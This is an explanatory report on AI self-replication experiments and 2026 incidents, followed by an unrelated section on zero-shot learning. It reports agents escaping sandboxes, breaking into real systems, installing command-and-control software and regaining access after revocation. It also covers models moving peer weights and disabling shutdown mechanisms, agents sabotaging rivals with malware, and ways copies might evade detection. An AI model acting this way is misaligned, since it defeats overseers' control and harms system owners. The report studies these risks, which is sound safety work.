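The December 2024 paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* covered two open-weight models with about 70 billion weights each. Meta's Llama 3.1 made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine of ten, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. The agents were told only to "replicate yourself". Each had to work out which files it consisted of and how to copy and adapt them to run elsewhere, according to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*. One agent shut itself down when it restarted the computer to try to fix a fault.

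Ten trials per model are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of roughly 24% to 76%, and nine successes with a rate of 60% to 98%, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

In the 2025 test, the agent worked in one container on a large server and had to get a copy running in a second container on the same server. The instruction included the address and credentials for a login service, a simplified imitation of how customers sign in to a cloud provider. After logging in, the agent had to transfer its weights and harness, install the software they needed, and start the model and harness. The researchers deliberately left some of that software off the list the agent could see. They gave it no step-by-step guide, but its folder contained a script for starting the model, so for that step it only had to find the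 script and run it correctly.

Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial counted as a success if the model and the harness were running in the second container and answered a tester's greeting.

Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion did best, each succeeding in seven of ten attempts. A 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to replicate more often (a correlation of 0.69), and none with an average score below 39 succeeded. This suggests that the task requires ordinary computer skills more than any special ability to replicate.

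The figure of 11 out of 32 counts every system that succeeded at least once in ten trials, though the number is nine in one passage of the paper. A system with a true success rate of 5% would be counted 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one with a rate of 20% would be missed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Another set of trials might well have produced a count of nine or thirteen.

Pan and colleagues present their result as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on parts of the replication task and reported that the models failed several of them. Pan's team suspects that the companies' harnesses didn't bring out everything the models could do. The team's own harness made the model explain the current state, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead before each action.

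The harness may have affected the results, but the tests also differed in difficulty. Google DeepMind's agents had to start a machine on Google's actual cloud service, while the Fudan agents used the local imitation and had been given credentials. The Fudan task was harder in that the agent had to copy its own model and harness and complete every step in one run. In the companies' tests, the agent only had to install a small standard model. A weaker model passing the Fudan test therefore doesn't prove that the companies underestimated their own models.

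### Did this cross a "red line"?

Pan and colleagues call self-replication without human intervention a red line that AI development should not cross. They note that several international statements on AI safety list it as one, and that leading AI companies rank it at the highest level of risk in their own threat models. They also stress that the agent did more than copy and paste, because the copy ran as a working system, independent of the original and with the same functions. It could therefore, in principle, make further copies. An agent that only installs some other model produces a system that can't copy itself.

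The usual objection is that a copy in the next container falls far short of the danger behind the red line, which was that systems would spread where nobody wants them and nobody could switch them off. The Fudan researchers could delete both containers at any time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the work, points out that the agents fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which also involves obtaining money and computers. BGR objects that the models followed an order, so the experiment is little evidence of what a model would do on its own.

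Both objections seem right, and both are consistent with the copying having worked. The commentary accepts that the researchers may have crossed a red line, and suggests asking which of several possible lines matters.

The strongest argument for drawing the line early is that it leaves time to respond. Pan and colleagues hope their findings will give governments time to agree on rules before more capable systems arrive. If the official line were a copy that survives on the open internet despite attempts to remove it, the first confirmed crossing would come too late to prevent anything. But a line that a weak model crosses whenever someone gives it a password and an empty machine is hard to enforce, since any developer who releases weights has more or less crossed it already. It would be more useful to track whether models can overcome the obstacles between that test and the real danger, such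 as getting into a machine without permission.

### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues added an easy version of that obstacle. The target machine ran a web application with one planted weakness and no other defences. In a single instruction, the researchers told the agent to break in, find login details, and get a full copy of a model and its harness installed on the machine. For the Qwen agents, a second agent handled the installation so that it could start with an empty context. The researchers switched off the approval step that normally lets a user check each command. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a prompt.

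Before this study, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had scored the component skills separately in RepliBench, and the Fudan team had tested copying without a break-in. Air and colleagues believe they are the first to combine a break-in with a full copy of a model's own weights. Euronews (2026) described the claim more broadly, as being the first to show AI self-replication.

The table gives the results on the main target. The last column includes the runs in which the model refused.

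| Agent | Weights copied | Successes, refusals excluded | Rate | Rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
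| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for open-weight models, because users can retrain them not to refuse. It is less reasonable for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs and whose weights OpenAI has not released.

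Gaining control of the target was easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Qwen3.6-35B gained control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%.

Better tools might fix much of this. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another experiment in which the agent had ready-made tools for the copying steps. That agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and replicated 88% of the time, which gives about 37% for the whole chain (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88). Copying was the most reliable step. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the tools may not fully explain the result.

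### What rose from 6% to 81%

AI Signal Daily's *Palisade, Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5, ByteDance* summarised the Palisade study as a rise in self-replication success "from 6 to 81 percent in a year". Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 2 times in 36, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 29 times in 36, so the gap is nine months. Both attacked the same target with the same kind of harness. The results are compatible with true success rates of about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, so luck can't explain the rise. Most of the rise came between Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Opus 4.6.

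But neither model replicated itself, because the agents had no access to Claude's weights, which Anthropic keeps on its own servers. They broke into the target and installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose files the researchers had placed on the first machine. The study measured how much better Claude had become at breaking into an easy target and setting up a language model there. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

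Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first copy. If it installs Qwen on a new machine, Qwen would carry out the next attack, with a success rate of 19% or less.

The 6% figure is also the bottom of the paper's range for Qwen3.5-122B, which "succeeds in 6–19% of attempts". That range covers three successive stages of one experiment, in which copies made further copies, and does not show progress over time.

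Air and colleagues also compare the open-weight models with older closed ones, noting that Qwen3.5-122B, at 19%, did better than Opus 4 and GPT-5. This comparison is less controlled because the Qwen runs used off-the-shelf coding harnesses and split the job between two agents, while each Claude or GPT agent worked alone in a simple custom harness.

### Copies that make copies

A copy that can't copy itself is not much of a threat, so Air and colleagues tested whether copies could. They saved the state of a target after a successful run, started the copied Qwen3.5-122B from that state and had it attack a new target with a different weakness. The success rate was 19% for the original, 9% for the copies it had made and 6% for the next generation. The copies have the same weights as the original, so the decline probably comes from the different targets or from a slightly worse set-up left behind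 on each machine.

If the three stages were independent and each agent had one attempt, all three would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). But a failed attempt doesn't destroy the agent that made it, so it can try again. The copies will spread if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. That takes just over three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. Copies can therefore spread even at a low success rate if there are plenty of suitable targets and nobody reacts to the failures.

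The researchers also ran a complete chain outside their containers, with Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to the agent on the first machine. It broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the new copy, which did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers then stopped it.

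This chain is the clearest demonstration so far of a model copying itself repeatedly, but the researchers did much of the work in advance. They rented the machines, planted a weakness on each target, and set up every machine so that a fixed name led to the next one. Each machine also had a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few of the computers exposed to the internet are likely to have. The chain shows that three steps in a row are possible, but one completed chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

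### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI models, studied whether a model could spread without such chips, through badly secured household electronics such as TV boxes and smart ovens. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the team split replication into four stages: scanning the network, getting access to a device, setting up a model on it, and moving on to the next. The team concentrated on the set-up and left out the break-in, on the grounds that earlier work had shown small models can manage that.

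The best-known result comes from a test on eight emulated Android devices, software imitations of real ones. An agent based on GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Saxton (2026) adds in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that a firewall separated the test from outside networks and that the devices did not ask for a password. Anthropic calls the results an upper bound for that reason.

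GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself to any of these devices, since it is far too large for them. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) explains that it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each target. Freedom Bunker is openly hostile to Anthropic, but 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* also reports that GLM-5.2 spread another model. So GLM-5.2 drove each further step from its server, rather than the Llama models it installed. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread. By the definition used so far, this wasn't self-replication, because a large model installed a small one eight times.

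Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 38% to 96%. The task was demanding, though, in that a trial counted as a success only if the agent reached all eight devices. If the installations were independent and the agent had one attempt at each, an overall rate of 80% would require about 97% reliability per device (0.8^(1/8)), and even a rate of 38% would require about 89%.

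Press accounts differ on how many models passed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* says GLM-5.2 was the only tested open-weight model to complete the whole test. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could do it. Both accounts can be true if the stronger models were closed.

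The small models did well on single stages. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, set up a Llama model on eight of nine types of hardware but could not complete the whole cycle. It improved when it received records of what earlier agents had tried. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones, while 24 Chasa gives a range of 61% to 84%. Nobody retrained the model between generations, so any such gain came from the notes in its context. A replicating agent could pass on such notes with each copy, although they might be of little use on a device unlike any its predecessors had encountered.

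Anthropic expects small models to be capable of the full cycle by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and says that small models carrying their own weights would follow soon after. This is an extrapolation, and the company says "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* also notes that the experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

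Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the scenario worth studying but warns against treating it as a prediction, because nobody knows how likely it is. Freedom Bunker suspects a political motive, arguing that the paper builds a case for restricting the release of capable open-weight models without Anthropic having to call for a ban on Chinese ones. Such a motive could bias the forecast and the choice of examples, but it wouldn't change how many devices GLM-5.2 reached.

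### Are the weights too large to move unnoticed?

Many security experts doubt that a language model could spread like a computer worm, because models are much larger than worms. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, adds that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos currently needs too much computing power to replicate itself. He is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

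At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.5-122B takes up 244 gigabytes. Transferring it would take about 33 minutes over a fast connection of one gigabit per second, and 27 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Qwen3.6-27B would take about 7 minutes and 6 hours respectively. Transfer time is therefore an obstacle between homes, but not a serious one between data centres. Detection depends on whether anyone is monitoring the traffic, and large transfers are more common in a data centre than in an office.

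Two of Palisade's results weaken the objection. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B although it has less than a quarter of the weights, so newer models can be both smaller and better at this. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights to the target from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of sending them from the first machine. It did this without being prompted to, and somebody monitoring the first machine would not have seen a large transfer leave it. Downloading works only for models whose weights are public, so Watkins's point about Mythos still holds.

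Even a 27-billion-weight model needs a powerful chip to run at a useful speed. Anthropic's researchers ran a model of similar size, Google's 26-billion-weight Gemma 4, on much weaker hardware. They linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory, because the model would not have fitted on any one of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second, or about 1,400 an hour. If replicating once took 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, the boxes would need three days, which fits Anthropic's estimate that such a system would take days to double in number. People had connected the boxes and set up the model, so the test showed that cheap devices can run a model of this size, but did not show that the model could have taken them over.

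Smaller models are faster and fit on a single device, but they make more mistakes. Saxton tried a 768-megabyte version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights on the small computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

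This trade-off is the main weakness in the argument that AI models could form a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). The model that completed Anthropic's test needs a server, and the models that fit on cheap devices did not complete it. Such a botnet would also have little computing power. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, a botnet of that size would have the computing power of about 40 specialised AI chips. Anthropic suggests that a replicator might therefore target the processors in data centres, where it would face better defences.

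A slow system could still be hard to remove, since it would have no central server to switch off. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that he worries about a worm that can improvise new ways into devices. Ordinary worms can't do that, so fixing the weakness they rely on stops them from spreading.

*Anthropic предупреждает* cites an earlier botnet, Mirai, in which isolating infected connections removed 92% of infections in 14 days. At a constant rate, that halves the number of infections about every 3.8 days. If internet providers everywhere could match this, a replicator would die out unless it doubled in less than 3.8 days. Anthropic's estimate of "days" could be shorter or longer than that. The comparison also assumes that the defences keep working, but Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to them.

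## Has any AI system replicated itself outside a test, or without being told to?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a model copying its own weights to a computer without the owner's consent and then running there. Malware has copied itself for decades, but Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, said in May 2026 that as far as he knew, nobody had done this with language models outside a test (Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). There may be unreported cases, since someone could try it with an open-weight model and never tell anybody.

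Copying itself outside a test and copying itself without being told to are separate behaviors. A criminal could order an open-weight model to spread through other people's computers. A model could also copy weights unprompted while still inside a laboratory's test environment. There is some evidence of unprompted copying, though mostly of other models' weights.

### The breaches of 2026

The most serious incident so far began at OpenAI with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could get software packages only through a storage service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July agents got Artifactory to send requests to the internet for them. Two days later, an agent found 14 working login tokens for Hugging Face in a public dataset. Another then uploaded a file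 that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials when they processed it. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

OpenAI did not mention any copied weights in its account of the attack. This doesn't prove that none were copied, but the investigation was detailed, and OpenAI would probably have reported a transfer that large and important. The agents were running in evaluations at OpenAI, so their models presumably stayed on the company's machines. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, according to The Record.

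The agents did install a program on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds, it fetched a list of commands, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. If the agents had stopped sending commands, it would have kept checking for new ones and done nothing else. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Hugging Face's description of "self-migrating command-and-control", which sounds like replication, but command-and-control software only relays an attacker's orders.

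The agents weren't trying to escape from OpenAI either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198.

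The agents' goals drifted, which could still be a reason to worry about replication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and access to login tokens for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI describes no attempt to reach the weights from there, but a model trying to obtain its own weights would presumably start with that kind of access. OpenAI later moved the weights of the model mainly responsible into restricted storage.

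The breach prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in three incidents, involving six runs. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

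In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. In the third, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time.

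Anthropic says Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of these incidents. This is more explicit than OpenAI's account, but it is a company's report on its own model. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR. In the PyPI case, 15 computers ran code that Claude had written, but none ran Claude itself.

### Do models copy weights unasked?

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, that tested whether models would protect one another from being shut down. Each of seven models worked for a fictional AI company, where it graded another model or managed files that included the other model's weights. If it did the job properly, the other model would be shut down. The instructions didn't mention preventing the shutdown. The model learned about its relationship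 with the other one from documents in the test environment.

All seven models protected the other model at significant rates, though in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. In one case it changed the date on the file to make it eligible for transfer. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

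The 97% is the highest rate in any condition. In those trials, Gemini 3 Pro moved another model's file, which is the first step of replication, but someone would still have to start the copy. Gemini 3 Pro did much less to protect itself. It disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1% of trials when no other model was involved, and in 31% when another model was present.

Futurism mentions an older simulation in which an earlier version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it was about to be shut down.

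There is disagreement about how much such results depend on the prompt. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published research on earlier experiments in which models had used blackmail and other covert methods to avoid being shut down. Kahn reports that the behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which companies rarely use in their real prompts.

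Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not contain such language either, so it doesn't explain her results. But a prompt can influence a model in other ways. Documents about a trusted colleague who is about to be deleted read like the opening of a story, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may continue it. Song's team lists four possible explanations: role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Song says they don't know which is right.

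The reason a model copied a file makes no difference to the server's owner, but it matters for predicting how often this will happen in ordinary work. Testing how often the same models rescue an ordinary database that somebody has marked for deletion would help show the reason. If they do so nearly as often, the behaviour has little to do with the file being an AI model.

The team also ran the file task in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved the weights. This makes it less likely that an artificial harness caused the behaviour, although the scenario itself was invented.

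Agents have also acted against their overseers' wishes in other ways. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Self-copying programs

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents released self-copying programs against one another. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the researchers gave three copies of the same model a virtual machine each and a shared piece of Python software. One agent had to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None knew about the others, and their instructions could not all be carried out.

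Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another's changes as deliberate sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. In some runs, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted and stopped fighting. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often ended the conflict by force or failed to resolve it. However, Anthropic's most advanced models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, so the 98% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 was peaceful.

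Nobody had asked for malware, so the study is evidence that agents may write self-copying programs unprompted when something blocks their work. But such a program doesn't copy the model, because it contains no weights and may be only a few kilobytes long. It can follow the instructions that Claude wrote into it, including one to copy itself again, but it can't work out what to do when they fail. It would have to contact a running model for that, and whoever controls the model could cut the program off.

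Some agents come closer to copying themselves because they don't need to move any model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how small text files of about 50 kilobytes define agents such as those built with the OpenClaw framework. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, at 244 gigabytes, are roughly five million times larger. An agent could send its files to another machine, where a new harness would load them and call a model over the internet. The copy would have the same instructions and notes as the original and would probably behave much like it.

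Such a copy would be much harder to spot in transit than a large set of weights. Like any copied harness, it would stop working if the company running the model cut it off, unless the files also worked with another provider's model. The post describes this as a threat that could plausibly develop, not as something that has happened.

### What would lasting independence take?

Keeping a copy running indefinitely is much harder than running one for an afternoon on a stolen server. The copy would need machines powerful enough to run the model, a way to pay for them or use them for free, and a way to survive people's attempts to remove it.

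If renting a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, or about $1,440 a month, a copy that earns $1,000 a month will run out of money. One that earns $2,160 can pay its own rent and half the rent of another copy, so the number of copies could grow by 50% a month as long as there is enough paid work. Small differences in earnings could therefore determine whether the copies spread or die out.

There is little evidence that agents can earn money by themselves in the real world. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package on PyPI, and it tried to get a phone number so it could register one. It tried several ways of getting money for the number, all of which failed, and eventually found a free email provider that didn't block it. The identity checks that models failed in RepliBench would also make it harder to earn and spend money, at least with companies that require them.

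An agent doesn't need an income if it can steal computing power. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base without paying. But an agent that does this has to stay hidden, because the owner of a stolen machine has good reason to take it back.

Machines that are both badly protected and powerful enough are also hard to find, but Palisade Research supplied them in its test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator, also by Palisade, that assumes an unlimited supply of such machines. In the simulator, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies of Qwen, not of itself, in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit.

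CleverHans, a website about machine-learning security research, describes an experimental worm that runs its language model on the more powerful machines it has taken over, while weaker machines send their queries to those. The worm spread only through a controlled network, but this design would let it use household devices that couldn't run the model themselves. It would still need some powerful machines, and defenders could concentrate on finding them.

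How long a copy would survive depends partly on how quickly people notice it, and detection times varied widely in the 2026 incidents. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour. OpenAI received several warnings from late June onwards but didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. When Anthropic contacted the organisations Claude had broken into, the two it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April. A running copy of a model should be easier to notice than a brief break-in, because it keeps expensive chips busy continuously.

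Agents can also regain access after a company tries to shut them out. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a decryption key and other material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company could stop them by ending the test and shutting down their models. A developer would not be able to stop a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's server this way.

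METR judged the risk from rogue replication to be low when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. In RepliBench, published the same year, Black and colleagues also found no credible threat of self-replication from the five models they tested. Neither judgement covers the models behind the 2026 breaches, which could find previously unknown security flaws and move through a company's systems for days.

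Anthropic's forecast that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 is less reassuring. It is compatible with METR's view, because METR was judging one model from 2025 and Anthropic was forecasting what later models will be able to do. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic also expects such systems to spread slowly. If Anthropic is right, defenders would have some time to react, but only if somebody noticed the first copies.

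## What is zero-shot learning and how is it measured?

When the term "zero-shot learning" appeared in 2009, it had a narrower meaning than it does when applied to today's chatbots. It referred to the problem of getting a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "horse" and "tiger", to recognise a class that was absent from its training examples. The name plays on "one-shot learning", in which a program learns a class from a single example.

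### Recognising a zebra from a description

Suppose a classifier has been trained on photographs of horses, cows and tigers, but not zebras. A person could still describe a zebra as a horse-like animal with stripes. The classifier can use this description only if it has learned to detect attributes as well as whole animals. It might have separate detectors for hooves, manes, stripes and claws, learning stripes from the tigers and manes from the horses. People also supply a list of animals and their attributes, including the zebra.

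For a new photograph, each detector outputs a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The classifier then picks the animal whose attributes are closest to these numbers, measured by the sum of the squared differences.

| | Hooves | Mane | Stripes | Claws | Distance from photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
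| Cow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Tiger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |

The classifier picks "zebra" without having been trained on pictures of zebras. It uses a correct description of a zebra, and its training covered every attribute in that description. Without the tigers in the training data, the stripe detector could not have learned to recognize stripes, and the classifier would probably have labeled the zebra a horse. It also could not have named an animal that wasn't on its list.

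In 2009, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues set out this two-step method in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* and used it to guess which word a person was thinking about. Nine people looked at 60 words, such as "bear" and "truck", each with a drawing, and thought about the object while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Online workers answered 218 questions about each word, for instance whether you can hold the object. A simple statistical model learned to predict these answers from the scans, and the program chose the word whose answers were closest to the predictions.

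After training on 58 words, the model matched scans to the two words left out with 80.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder test with 941 candidate words, it picked the exact word in 26 of 540 cases (about 5%), while guessing would have given less than one correct answer. Some of the wrong answers were close, such as "jeep" for "truck".

The program did worse when it had to choose from only the original 60 words, 59 of which it had trained on. It picked the new word in 12 of 540 cases, compared with nine expected from random guessing. Palatucci and colleagues note that the model is biased towards words in its training data, which probably explains why the shorter list was harder.

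Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, applied the same idea to photographs. They collected over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and described each kind by 85 attributes. They argued that recognising objects without training pictures is the normal situation, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and only a few have collections of labelled pictures.

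### Seen classes, unseen classes and the harmonic mean

In the strict form of the test, researchers train the classifier on pictures of one group of classes, the seen classes, and test it on pictures of another, the unseen classes. They may adjust its settings only on a third group, separate from both. They also calculate accuracy for each class and average the results. A classifier that gets 90% of 900 horse pictures and 10% of 100 okapi pictures right therefore scores 50%, rather than the 82% it would score if all the pictures were counted together.

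The original test allows only unseen classes as answers, which makes it much easier. For example, if zebras and pandas are unseen classes and horses are a seen class, a classifier can label a zebra correctly without being able to distinguish it from a horse. In real use, a picture may show an animal from either a seen or an unseen class, so generalised zero-shot learning tests the classifier on both and allows every class as an answer.

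This gives two accuracies, S on seen classes and U on unseen ones, which researchers usually combine with the harmonic mean:

H = 2SU/(S + U)

The harmonic mean (H) is high only when accuracy on seen classes (S) and accuracy on unseen classes (U) are both high. If S is 80% and U is 20%, H is 2 × 80 × 20/100 = 32%, while the ordinary average is 50%. A classifier that recognises every familiar animal and no new ones also averages 50%, but its H is zero.

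### Unseen classes that weren't unseen

By 2017 there were many zero-shot methods, but their published scores were hard to compare. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, tested ten of them under the same conditions and found a flaw in the standard split between seen and unseen classes.

The methods used a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. That network had already learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and some of the "unseen" test classes were among them. The overlap covered seven of the 12 test classes in a small dataset called aPY, including the zebra, and six of the ten in Lampert's animal dataset, including the leopard and the giant panda. The network had therefore trained on labelled pictures of these animals, even though the zero-shot method had not.

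Xian and colleagues made new divisions in which none of the test classes were among the 1,000. The table shows the accuracy of five of the methods on the animal dataset. The first two columns of scores are for the original test, which has ten possible answers. The last three are for the generalised test on the new division, which has all 50 animals as possible answers.

| Method | Old division | New division | Unseen animals (U) | Seen animals (S) | H |
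|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 57.1% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| CONSE | 63.6% | 45.6% | 0.4% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| SYNC | 72.2% | 54.0% | 8.9% | 87.3% | 16.2% |
| SJE | 76.7% | 65.6% | 11.3% | 74.6% | 19.6% |
| ALE | 78.6% | 59.9% | 16.8% | 76.1% | 27.5% |

DAP, which detects attributes one by one as in the zebra example, got 44.1% right when choosing among ten new animals. When the 40 familiar animals were also possible answers, it recognised none of the new ones. ALE, which learns how well a picture fits a whole description, still recognised some. The ordinary averages of S and U, 44.4% for DAP and 46.5% for ALE, barely show this difference.

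All ten methods scored between 9 and 20 points lower on the new division of the animal dataset. The leaked classes may not explain the whole drop, because the new division also has different test animals, which may be harder to recognise. On aPY, where more than half the test classes had leaked, eight of the ten methods scored higher on the new division. Better evidence of a leak is that every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest, although common animals may also be easier to recognise. A cleaner test would keep the same test animals and retrain the network without them.

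Other researchers adopted the principle. The 2018 paper *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* treats any overlap with the network's earlier training as a violation of the zero-shot rule, and also reports results on the new divisions.

Scores also depend heavily on the number of possible answers. When Xian and colleagues tested eight methods on about 20,000 unseen ImageNet classes, the best got 0.96% right. That is nearly 200 times better than guessing, but still too low to be much use for identifying objects.

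### From unseen classes to unseen datasets

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) uses the term more broadly, to mean generalizing to unseen datasets rather than unseen classes. OpenAI's model, CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, so it had presumably seen many captioned examples of classes such as zebras. Its tests on datasets such as ImageNet were zero-shot because it hadn't trained on the labeled pictures that came with them.

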